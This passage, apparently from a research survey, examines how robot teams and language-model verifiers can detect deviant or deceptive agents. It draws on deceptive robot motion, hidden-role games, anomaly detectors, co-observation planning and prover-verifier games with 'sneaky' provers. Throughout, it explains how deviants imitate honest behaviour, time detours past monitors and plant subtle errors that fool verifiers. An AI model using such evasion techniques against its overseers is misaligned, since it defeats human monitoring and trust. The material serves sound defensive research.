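The honest trips may even make the loss more likely. An observer who still believes that deviants take the left corridor only 10% of the time divides the odds of deviance by 9.5 after each trip through it. Three independent trips lower the observer's estimate from 5% to about 1 in 16,000. If deviants imitate perfectly, the real chance is still 5%. An observer who acts on the lower figure might send the robot on errands near the vault.

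A good record is therefore evidence only of honest conduct so far, unless a deviant would have had to give up something important to act the same way. The team can prevent a later deviant act by making it impossible, as with the permanently shut door that Rani and colleagues describe. It can also keep deviants uncertain about when anyone is watching, so that they have to imitate honest teammates all the time.

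### How a decoy misleads observers

A deviant may be able to pass without copying a whole honest trip, as long as it looks as if it is heading somewhere permitted until the last moment. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa studied how a robot could do this in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), and their *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) extended the work to seven user studies. The robot in these experiments had a goal to hide, but it wasn't on a team with a legibility norm.

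First, six novices and an animation designer drew deceptive paths for a dot with two or three possible goals. In about two-thirds of the cases with two goals, the novices exaggerated the dot's movement towards a decoy and then sent it to the real goal. In 14% the dot alternated between the goals, and in 5% its path made both goals look equally likely for as long as possible.

The researchers computed decoy paths with much the same score they used for legible motion, but with the decoy in place of the true goal. A robot that can follow a legibility norm therefore has most of what it needs to fake compliance.

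In an online test with 234 usable responses, people saw one of four paths up to an early, middle or late point and guessed the goal. The three deceptive paths, one drawn by a novice, one by the animator and one by the computer, all misled people significantly more than the direct path did. But the computed path had to turn smoothly towards the real goal, and by the late point 65% of its viewers had guessed correctly.

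In another test of the strategies, with 313 usable responses, the decoy misled people most, followed by the ambiguous path and then the alternating one. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were unsure, but a surprising number were confident that the dot was heading for one goal, even though it was moving straight up the middle. The confident viewers did not notice the ambiguity, which an observer must do before treating it as evidence.

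The method also worked with a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, in a study with 120 people. When the arm finally turned towards its real target, some viewers explained it away. One thought the arm was only adjusting its position to reach the bottle it had first approached.

### What people infer after a deception

To find out how people react to being deceived, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against the robot arm. Each player had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds and used a decoy in the next.

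Seven of the 12 participants thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had designed the movement by hand, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell significantly, while ratings of its skill as an adversary rose. One person kept trusting the robot because it had broken no rule, but others said they now knew it could trick them.

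With so few participants, the seven-to-five split is only a rough guide. The players also knew that the robot was their opponent, whereas a guard who expects teammates to be honest may be even more inclined to blame a false start on the mechanics. A team should therefore record such turns instead of relying on the guard to find them suspicious.

A decoy becomes much less effective when a robot uses it repeatedly. If there are only two goals and the robot always points to the wrong one, an observer can work out the right one by elimination. Dragan and colleagues report that the best strategy for a single encounter was no longer effective in a repeated game.

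They modelled this as a game in which the robot signals truthfully or lies, and the person trusts or distrusts the signal. The person gains 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. If the robot lies with probability q, the person can expect

if trusting: (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

if distrusting: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

When q is one-half, both are zero, and the person learns nothing from the signal. A robot playing alone therefore has to tell the truth half the time to keep the person from learning anything from its lies.

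A deviant in a large team may not need to be truthful to pass, because its honest teammates keep the team's signals reliable overall. If one robot in 20 is a deviant and it always lies, 95% of the team's signals are still true. An observer who trusts them all will usually be right. To catch the liar, the observer has to keep a separate record for each robot, and even this fails if the deviant needs to lie only once.

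The norm also makes a decoy less conspicuous, because honest members of a team that requires exaggeration exaggerate too. In a game, by contrast, exaggeration would make an opponent suspicious, as one participant pointed out when asked to deceive with their own arm.

### What a team can secure when traitors know its strategy

The calculations so far used fixed stop rates, but a team can plan for deviants that know its rules. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work out how well an honest majority can do in games such as Mafia, where the traitors hidden among the players know one another but most honest players don't know who is on their side.

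The honest team is assumed to commit to a strategy first. The traitors learn it and choose their best response, which often includes pretending to be honest. The honest team's expected payoff against that response is therefore the least it can expect, whatever the traitors do.

If the traitors instead had to fix their strategy first, the honest players could easily find them by then agreeing on a long random passphrase. Anyone who failed to announce it would be a traitor. A secret legibility norm would work similarly, but only until a deviant learned it. A compromised robot would probably know it from the start.

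How much the team can secure also depends on how its members communicate. Suppose five players, one of them a traitor, each choose heads or tails at the same time, and the honest players win only if all five choices match.

| What the honest players have | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No communication | 6.25% |
| Public messages | 6.25% |
| Public and private messages | 16.7% |
| Private coordination and known roles | 50% |

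Public messages don't help because the traitor hears them too. It pretends to cooperate during the discussion, then picks the side that the others are less likely to choose. With private messages, the honest players can run a cryptographic protocol that acts as a trusted coordinator, provided they are more than half of the team. The coordinator tells each player what to choose and sometimes gives one player a different instruction from the rest. A traitor sees only its own instruction, so it can't tell whether the others received the same one.

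The coordinator also limits what traitors can say. Each player reports what it has seen, and a report that no honest player could have sent reveals its sender as a traitor. Traitors therefore have to imitate honest players, which leaves them fewer ways to interfere. This helps the team even if it never identifies the traitors.

A small piece of shared information can help more. In another of the paper's games, two honest players and one traitor vote for a leader, and the leader's side wins. The traitor can pretend to be honest, so the honest players win at most two-thirds of the time. But if the honest players' cards carry different marks, they can announce the marks and always win. If the traitor copies one mark, the other is still unique, and the player who announced it must be honest.

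This depends on a dealer who gives the marks only to honest players. A warehouse operator usually doesn't know which robots are honest, and a robot that an attacker takes over keeps any mark it had.

The same researchers computed exact results for *Avalon*, a game in which players choose teams for up to five missions. The honest side needs three successes, and a traitor on a mission can make it fail. An honest player called Merlin may know who the traitors are, but the traitors also win if they identify Merlin at the end. A traitor called Mordred is hidden from Merlin. Percival, who is honest, sees Merlin and a traitor called Morgana but can't tell which is which.

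| Special roles | Honest side wins, 5 players | Honest side wins, 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | not computed |

If everyone knew the roles, the honest side could always win. With five players and no special roles, hiding two traitors reduces its chance of winning to 30%. Carminati and colleagues prove that in other five-player games, hiding two traitors can reduce a certain win to as little as a one-in-ten chance, because the honest players may have to guess which of the ten possible pairs are the traitors.

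Merlin more than doubles the honest side's chances, so one honest member with independent information can make a large difference even when the traitors imitate as well as they can. Merlin must also imitate, by acting like an honest player who knows nothing. Likewise, a guard on a team that has a private source of information should avoid revealing that source through the stops it makes.

These figures are calculated for perfect players who can exchange private messages, with a known number of traitors. The researchers suspect that humans would be unable to understand most of the best strategies. A team using one might be well protected against traitors but hard for a human supervisor to follow, which would defeat one purpose of a legibility norm.

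### Scoring teammates against predicted actions

Learning agents rarely have an exact solution like the one for Avalon, but they can learn what normal behaviour looks like. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) trained agents to watch one another for signs that an attacker had taken over a teammate. Their experiments included a deviant but no legibility norm.

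Once the team had learned its task, each agent trained a neural network to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. It then gave every teammate a normality score:

score = average of log(predicted probability of the action taken ÷ predicted probability of the likeliest action)

The score is zero if the teammate always takes the most likely action, and it falls when the teammate does something unusual. The agent raises an alarm if the score drops below a threshold. Unlike a likelihood ratio, the score doesn't require a list of forbidden goals or a model of how deviants behave.

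Suppose the network has learned that honest robots take the left corridor 95% of the time. A trip through the left corridor scores 0 and one through the middle scores log(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94. Honest robots and deviants that imitate them both average −0.15, while a deviant that ignores the norm averages −2.65. The detector depends on the norm, because if honest robots used both corridors equally, every trip would score 0.

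The researchers tested the detector in a hunting task, a foraging task and two battles from the computer game StarCraft II. In each, an attacker controlled one agent, and the other agents tried to detect it. Some attackers chose the agent's actions to do as much damage as possible, while others distorted what it saw. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random attacked game a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

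| Task | Attacker controls actions | Attacker distorts observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, 10 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
| Hunting | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

None of these attackers tried to avoid the detector. Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that had access to its predictions and thresholds. The new attackers earned a reward for damaging the team and for keeping a high normality score, and a weight λ set how cautious they were. More cautious attackers were harder to detect but usually did less damage, because they had to act more like the honest agent they had replaced.

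Foraging was an exception. There, one attacker did as much damage as one that made no attempt to hide, but the detector caught it in only about 20% of games. The researchers suggest that the agents may see too little of what their teammates see to judge their actions, or that the task may need such exact cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

The aware attackers tried to reduce the team's reward over a whole game, so the experiment did not test a deviant that behaves perfectly and then commits one valuable theft. The researchers did vary when the attacks began, and in the larger StarCraft battle, the most damaging attack took longer to detect when it started partway through a game, because the agent's earlier normal actions raised its average.

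The same averaging would protect a thief in the warehouse. A deviant that takes the left corridor 99 times and then goes through the middle to the vault has an average score of −0.03 over the 100 trips, which is better than the −0.15 of a typical honest robot, which strays into the middle corridor on one trip in 20. A detector that averaged only the last few trips would react more strongly to the theft, but it would also raise more false alarms about honest robots unless the team lowered the threshold.

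## Can plans and surroundings be arranged so that deviation shows?

Under a legibility norm, honest robots take a longer route so that an observer can tell where they are going. A team that controls the building or plans the routes can instead arrange them so that a robot doing its job efficiently already looks different from one doing something else. Honest robots may then need no detours, and the observer doesn't have to wonder how well they are following a norm.

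### Redesigning the floor

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how far an agent's actions in a given setting reveal its goal, and how a designer could best change the setting beforehand so that any agent reveals its goal as early as possible.

They rate a setting by its *worst-case distinctiveness*, the longest stretch an efficient agent can act before its behaviour rules out all goals but one. For two goals, it is

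the number of steps in the longest opening that a cheapest plan for one goal shares with a cheapest plan for the other

With more than two goals, the pair with the longest shared opening determines the value. A value of zero means the first step always reveals the goal.

Pozanco, Fraga Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, give an example on a five-by-five grid. A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row and heads for one of the two top corners, moving up, down, left or right. Each corner is six steps away, four up and two sideways. If the robot goes up first, it can take four steps before it has to turn toward one corner, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

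The designer then closes the passage from the starting square to the one above it. The robot now has to start by moving left or right, and a step in the wrong direction would lengthen its trip, so its first step shows which corner it is heading for. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. Each corner is still six steps away, so the change doesn't lengthen an honest robot's trip.

Closing the wrong passage can make a robot's behaviour less informative. In the corridor example, closing the middle corridor would send every robot through the left one, whatever its goal, so an observer who saw a robot there would learn nothing about its goal. The closure would only give a deviant further to walk. Keren and colleagues therefore developed a method that calculates which actions to remove.

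The same kind of calculation can be used to hide goals. Pozanco and colleagues remove four moves from the same floor, which forces the robot to take four steps before anyone can tell which corner it is heading for. A team might do this for a robot that carries valuables, and an attacker who controlled the doors could do it to keep the observer uncertain.

### When agents stray from the shortest route

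The first step reveals the goal only if robots take a shortest route. Suppose honest robots sometimes need eight steps instead of six, perhaps to steer round a spill, and the observer has to allow for this. A robot could then go left, up, right, and then up three more times, reaching the middle of the top row after six steps, with both corners still two steps away.

| | Passage open | Passage closed |
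|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to either corner | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Worst-case distinctiveness, shortest routes only | 4 | 0 |
| Worst-case distinctiveness, routes of up to 8 steps | 6 | 6 |

If the observer has to accept eight-step routes, closing this passage does not help in the worst case. The designer would have to look for other closures that still work when robots stray.

A deviant may take a longer route on purpose to hide its goal. With the passage closed, a deviant bound for the right-hand corner can go left once and then up four times, which looks like an efficient trip to the left-hand corner for all five steps. It then crosses to the right and arrives after eight steps, two more than necessary. While the passage was open, it could hide its goal for four steps without lengthening its trip. Whether the two extra steps deter the deviant depends on what it gains by imitation.

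Methods for recognising goals can exclude such deviants by assumption. *WoRD* (2026), which infers where a moving agent is heading, assumes that the agent acts the same whether or not anyone is watching. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren and colleagues, 2015) does consider agents that stray, deliberately or not, and *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh) also drops the assumption of perfect efficiency.

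Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, object that this earlier work describes imperfect agents by limiting how far they depart from the best plan. People often depart from it systematically, so Kasumba and colleagues learned a model of behaviour from data. They had 200 online workers play 15 games each, moving through a six-by-six grid to a given goal. A neural network trained on other players' moves predicted 84% of the moves in the test data, compared with 71% for a model in which players take the shortest route.

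The researchers then trained a second network to estimate the worst-case distinctiveness of a grid for players like these, and used its estimates to choose which squares to change. This is much faster than an exact search, which took more than an hour for a single 13-by-13 grid.

To test the redesigned grids, they recruited another 200 workers and gave each 30 grids in one of four versions. One group saw the original grids. A second saw grids redesigned by a simpler search that made the single best change at each step. The other two groups saw grids redesigned by the new method, one group with grids designed for players who take shortest routes and the other with grids designed for players who behave like those in the first study.

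The researchers compared workers heading for different goals in the same grid and counted the moves they shared. The grids designed with the learned model generally produced the least overlap. A program that inferred goals from the first part of a route was also most accurate on these grids, but it used the same learned model of behaviour, which may have given these grids an advantage.

All the workers were honest and had no reason to hide their goals. Kasumba and colleagues also assume that behaviour stays the same over time, whereas a deviant might change its route once it learned of the redesign. The redesigns could include up to 20 changes to a floor of 36 squares, and few warehouses could alter their layout that much.

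### Choosing where to look

An observer can also move cameras, which is easier than moving walls. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) gives the example of an observer who can place only one sensor and sees nothing else of an agent's route. The best place is one that the agent will probably pass if it has one goal and avoid if it has the other, because not detecting the agent is then evidence too. On the floor with the closed passage, a sensor on the square to the left of the start would distinguish efficient trips to the two corners.

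An observer could also change what agents gain from their actions. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how to choose incentives that make different types of agents behave differently, so that the observer can tell them apart.

A deviant can plan around a fixed sensor if it knows where the sensor is, but teammates that move and report what they see are harder to plan around.

### Robots that check one another

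In the warehouse study by Wardega and colleagues, the central planner already has every robot's route, so it only has to check whether each robot is where it reports being. In a *plan-deviation attack*, a compromised robot leaves its route and hides this with false reports. As long as it doesn't collide with or block another robot, the other robots' reports of their own positions stay the same, and the planner doesn't detect the deviation.

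The researchers' first defence is *co-observation*, in which each robot also reports which other robots it sees and where they are. The plan determines which robots each one should see at every step, so the planner can raise an alarm when an expected sighting is missing or a robot turns up in the wrong place. If robot A should pass robot B at step 5 but is still in the forbidden area, an honest B will report that it didn't see A, even if A lies about its own position.

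A deviant that knows everyone's route can still look for a period when no teammate will be near. The second defence is therefore to announce only the next few steps of the plan. In the paper's illustration, a compromised robot has found a detour through the forbidden area that takes it from step 1 to step 5, but it doesn't know whether a nearby robot will turn north at step 3 and see it.

Wardega and colleagues call an attacker *stealthy* if it leaves its route only when it is certain to reach the forbidden area unseen. Such an attacker will stay on its route if every forbidden detour could be exposed under at least one continuation of the announced plan. If the attacker can't rule out being seen, the planner doesn't have to schedule an observation that would expose the detour.

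Before announcing any steps, the planner checks whether they reveal too much:

1. It treats one robot as compromised and lets the others move anywhere they could go after their announced steps run out.
2. It finds the earliest moment when one of them might see the suspect.
3. It searches for a detour through the forbidden area that the suspect could complete unseen by then.
4. If it can't rule one out, it shortens the announcement, to a single step if necessary.

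The planner repeats this for every robot. On average, the check took 48 seconds with 10 robots and just over two minutes with 100.

The guarantee covers several compromised robots, but only if they don't know about one another and can't coordinate. The researchers argue that the planner would detect messages between them, and they assume that the robots have no other way to communicate. If two compromised robots, A and B, could coordinate, B could report seeing A in the right place while A was in the forbidden area.

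The attacker must also have no better way to predict the plan. A deviant that knew the day's orders and had a copy of the planning software might work out the hidden steps, and limiting the announcements would then protect the team less.

When the planner announced one step at a time, its announcements passed the check in about 98% of test scenarios. Longer announcements passed in about 90%, but only about 70% when there were just 10 robots on the floor. A failed check doesn't prove that an attack is possible, because the method sometimes rejects safe announcements.

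### How often the planner missed an attack

Wardega and colleagues tested their defences on 100 simulated floors of 32 by 32 squares, each with about 200 obstacles and between 10 and 100 robots. Robots could see only the squares next to them. Unlike the studies of floor design, these tests included deviants.

The guarantee doesn't cover *bold* attackers, which are willing to risk detection, so the researchers simulated them. In each run, a randomly chosen robot tried to reach a forbidden square while matching the expected sightings as closely as it could. The table gives the miss rate, which is the share of forbidden detours for which the planner raised no alarm.

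| Steps announced | Without co-observations | With co-observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | about 94% | 64% |

The miss rate was about 94% with neither measure. Short announcements alone reduced it by 14 percentage points, co-observations alone by 30, and both together by 78. A deviant can often avoid teammates whose routes it knows, and even when it doesn't know where they will be, it has little risk of being caught if they never report what they see.

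Operators may want to announce more than one step because longer announcements help a fleet cope with network delays and faults. An existing scheme built for this purpose revealed about 13 steps on average, and with co-observations the planner missed about 37% of the bold attacks. When the planner announced as many steps as its own check allowed, it missed 22% on floors with 100 robots. Crowded floors were safer because robots met more often.

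Bold attackers reached the forbidden square in less than 10% of cases when their longest gap between sightings was under 15 steps, but in about 70% when it was 40 steps. In some scenarios, such as when the compromised robot started near the forbidden area and far from its teammates, a bold attacker was certain to succeed without being seen.

In this system, honest robots are readable to the planner, but the planner's future checks are hidden from the robots. A legibility norm makes honest members readable but does not hide future checks, and signals that everyone can see also help a deviant time its attack. If members reported their intentions to the observer alone, the team would lose some of the coordination it gains when teammates can read one another's goals.

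### Leaving no time for a detour

A hidden schedule stops protecting the team if it leaks. *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning* (Yang and Tron, 2024) extends co-observation without relying on secrecy. It schedules sightings so close together that a robot can't visit a forbidden area between two of them and still be on time for the second.

Suppose a teammate sees a robot at point A and another is due to see it at point B. In between, the robot can have visited only places for which

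distance from A + distance to B < top speed × time between sightings

These places form an ellipse around A and B. If none of the ellipses overlaps a forbidden area, a robot that enters a forbidden area will miss its next sighting.

For example, A and B are 6 metres apart, and a robot covers at most half a metre per time step. A forbidden spot lies 3 metres to one side of the midpoint, so the route from A to B through this spot is about 8.5 metres long. If the sightings are 20 time steps apart, the robot can cover 10 metres and visit the spot unnoticed. If they are 16 steps apart, it can cover only 8 metres and would be late. An honest robot needs 12 steps, so it would still have 4 to spare.

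A plan that is secure in this sense ensures that an intrusion is detected but doesn't prevent it. Detection may come only when the robot fails to appear, and by then it may have done the damage. The prospect of being caught also does little to deter a deviant that needs to succeed only once and doesn't mind getting caught.

Such a plan may also be impossible. In one example, three robots had to map a 10-by-10-metre area with two forbidden zones. The planner found no secure solution until the researchers added a checkpoint, such as a fixed security camera. Even then, the secure routes left one corner unexplored.

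Yang and Tron's remedy is to add robots, so that at least one stays on each original route while others move between routes to provide the sightings. In the mapping example, the planner found a solution with three extra robots but not with two. With three, the robots covered much more of the map than under the first secure plan. Yang and Tron also tried examples with four and seven teams, all much smaller than the fleets in the study by Wardega and colleagues.

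Tight schedules leave little room for new orders. In *Distributed Online Task Assignment via Inexact ADMM for unplanned online tasks*, Yang and Tron (2025) let a robot leave its route for an unplanned task only if at least one teammate stays on the route and the robot returns before it would have had time to visit a forbidden area. The planner works out in advance the latest safe time to rejoin for each point on the route. If a robot couldn't finish the task and return by then, the team leaves the task undone.

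This partly solves the problem of honest robots looking like deviants when their orders change. The observer only needs to judge whether a robot came back on time, not why it left its route. The 2025 paper assumes that the attacker knows the whole motion plan, so the protection doesn't depend on keeping the plan secret. The paper tests the method only in simulation.

### When the reports may be false

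In their 2024 study, Yang and Tron consider only one compromised robot. They note that a plan that relied on teammates to watch one another would be more vulnerable if several robots in the same team were compromised. Their planner therefore gives priority to sightings by robots from other teams. For attacks by several robots, they point to a method from Wardega and colleagues' *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023).

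That method has no central planner. A robot that detects misconduct sends a signed accusation, which the others pass on until every honest robot has received it. A deviant can make false accusations, so the robots can't simply block every accused robot. The method assumes that honest robots accuse only deviants, so every accusation involves at least one deviant, either the accuser or the accused.

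Each robot uses this fact to build its blocklist. It selects the largest set of accusations in which no robot appears twice. If the team blocks both the accuser and the accused in each one, it loses at most one honest member for every deviant it removes. Since all honest robots eventually hear the same accusations and use the same procedure, they arrive at the same list.

Ambiguous behaviour is too weak a basis for such accusations, since many of the robots that show it may be honest, even under a norm. A missed sighting is stronger evidence if the schedule ensures that a working, honest robot would not be late. But an honest robot with a flat battery will also miss its sighting, so the team should rule out a breakdown before treating the absence as proof.

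## What happens when honest and deceptive models train against the same verifier?

In earlier sections, an observer watched an agent's movements to infer its goal. A language model mostly produces text, such as a worked solution to a problem, and the reader wants to know whether the solution is correct. A solution is legible if a weaker reader can check it and would notice an error. An honest model can write clearly to help the reader, but a deceptive one can copy that clarity to make a wrong solution look right, just as a deviant can copy an honest robot's route.

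In a *prover-verifier game*, a capable model (the *prover*) writes solutions, and a weaker model (the *verifier*) learns to judge whether they are correct. The game is based on interactive proofs in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. Anil and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2021 and tried it on small problems.

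In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to large language models. They used grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old. They trained a "helpful" prover to write convincing correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover, the deviant in this experiment, to write convincing wrong ones.

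### Completeness and soundness

A verifier can fail by rejecting good work or by accepting bad work. Kirchner and colleagues therefore ask for two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every solution.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write.

No real model meets either standard perfectly, so the researchers looked for approximations. If wrong solutions are rare, many of the solutions an imperfect verifier rejects may be correct, in the same way that many of the robots in the middle corridor were honest.

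Soundness here covers only provers of the same type as the helpful one. A verifier that is sound in this sense might still accept a wrong solution from a more capable model.

### One round of training

The researchers split the problems, all of which had known answers, into one half for the verifier and one for the prover. Each round then had four steps:

1. They collected equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. In the first round these came from an untrained prover, and later rounds added solutions from earlier provers.
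2. They trained a fresh verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. They trained a fresh prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that asked it at random to be helpful or sneaky. Both provers were therefore one model with two prompts.
4. In the main runs, they stopped once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new solutions then went into the next verifier's training data.

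The prover's reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the scores of other solutions to the same problem. The table gives an example with invented scores for four solutions.

| Score compared with the average | Is the solution correct? | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 above | Yes | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 above | No | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 below | Yes | −1 | −1 |
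| 1.5 below | No | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the third solution is correct but earns less than the second because the verifier found it unconvincing. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but under it the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

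To measure this, they trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. With the reward in the table, its AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5, no better than random guessing, throughout the last round. With the other reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart.

Imitation was therefore useful in training, because once the sneaky prover wrote in the same style as the helpful one, the verifier had to look for actual errors. The sneaky prover still had to include a mistake somewhere, since it earned a positive reward only for wrong answers.

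### How well people could judge the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or notes. They excluded four who did no better than chance and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. As training for correctness went on, people became slower and less accurate at judging the solutions, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve.

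In the game, by contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and more of them were correct.

However, this main study contained no sneaky solutions. Half of the solutions people saw were wrong, but they came from honest models, so the study shows only that people got better at catching honest mistakes, not deception.

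The evidence on deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which 10 people had a minute for each solution and became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed because people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it should have made the later rounds easier.

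The solutions also suggest that the errors became subtler. An early sneaky solution to a problem about unsold lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later one, about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint, correctly added up an area of 1,150 square feet, then divided by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of the solution followed from that error, so the flatmates would buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

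When GPT-4 graded small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion became sounder over the rounds, but the worst portion still scored very low. The flaw remained, but more of the work around it was correct. A hurried reader can easily miss such a flaw, though a program that checks each line separately might catch it.

### How hard the verifier was to fool

The sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. This might have happened only because it shared its weights with the helpful prover, so the researchers also trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards.

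These attacks took longer against verifiers from later rounds and against larger verifiers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used for initial training. Two of the three kinds of attack kept working against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round after the first. A deviant with more training time, or a method the researchers did not try, might still have succeeded.

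Training broke down when the verifier was much smaller or much larger. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and produced weak provers that wrote rambling solutions, perhaps because the verifier could not follow the maths. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the helpful prover became accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

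A team whose members all run on the same model should be cautious about also using that model as the guard. The guard would understand its teammates' work, but a deviant could use its own reactions to predict what the guard would miss.

### The legibility tax

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, while the prover trained only for correctness solved about 80%. This 20-point gap is the legibility tax in language models, and it is a larger sacrifice than the two extra steps through the left corridor. A team that accepted it would give up about a quarter of the correct answers it could have had.

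Newer research also finds that accuracy and legibility conflict, though not always as much. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning partway and gave the partial reasoning to other models to finish. They rewarded the first model when the others reached its answer. The method resembles the robotics tests in which viewers saw part of a movement and guessed the goal.

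Training two models only for reasoning that others could follow reduced their accuracy by 3.2 and 2.2 percentage points. Adding a separate training step for correct answers raised one of them, Qwen3-14B, to 1.8 points above its original accuracy, and its reasoning was still easier to follow than before training. Training for correctness alone would have raised its accuracy by about one point more.

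*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 models by how well weaker models could finish a problem when given part of the original model's reasoning. More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to the weaker ones (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness, but the third most accurate ranked first, so a capable model can still write reasoning that weaker models can use.

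Neither study included a deviant. In both, a weaker or similar model relied on the reasoning to reach an answer. A sneaky solution could also lead such a reader to a wrong answer.

### One model solves, another explains

Kirchner and colleagues thought their comparison might overstate the tax. Their prover had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text, but the reasoning that helps a model solve a problem may not be what a reader needs. They suggested training one model to solve problems and a second to turn its work into a readable proof.

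Kim and Lee built such a system. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's work in a form a verifier can check. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In the sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translation whenever the answer is correct; the solver no longer has to be correct every time. Soundness still means that the verifier accepts no argument for a wrong answer.

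Their theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the translator responds as well as it can. It states that such an equilibrium exists exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The argument that an equilibrium has these properties runs as follows:

- A perfect verifier is possible in principle, so at equilibrium the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives. It therefore accepts every correct translation.
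- If the verifier would accept some argument for a wrong answer, the sneaky translator could earn more by using it. At equilibrium, no such argument can exist.
- If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by changing it back.

The theorem describes the ideal outcome but doesn't show that training will reach it. A small model may be unable to judge every solution, and a translator may not find the best way to fool it. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, add that the guarantee for Anil and colleagues' original game holds only if the players' strategies are restricted. Without those restrictions, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable proof system.

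In the experiment, the solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. After eight rounds, the researchers tested the system on 1,024 maths problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover in an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

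The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less certain because the single prover there could not reason privately before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of its low score.

They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They observed that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but a shorter solution can leave out a step the reader needs. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asked for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator worked out 42 and 126, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps and answered 126. To tell which answer was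 right, a reader had to notice that the question asked for a total and do the final sum.

### Can a translator hide a solver's intent?

A translator counts as faithful in this system if it keeps the solver's final answer. It is also prompted to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward does not depend on this, so the translator could replace all the reasoning and still receive the full reward.

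The translator also has little incentive to expose a bad solution. When the solver's answer is wrong, the penalty for a faithful translation is at most about 1.7 if the verifier scores it above average and 2 if the verifier scores it below average. The translator therefore does best by making the wrong solution look slightly better than average.

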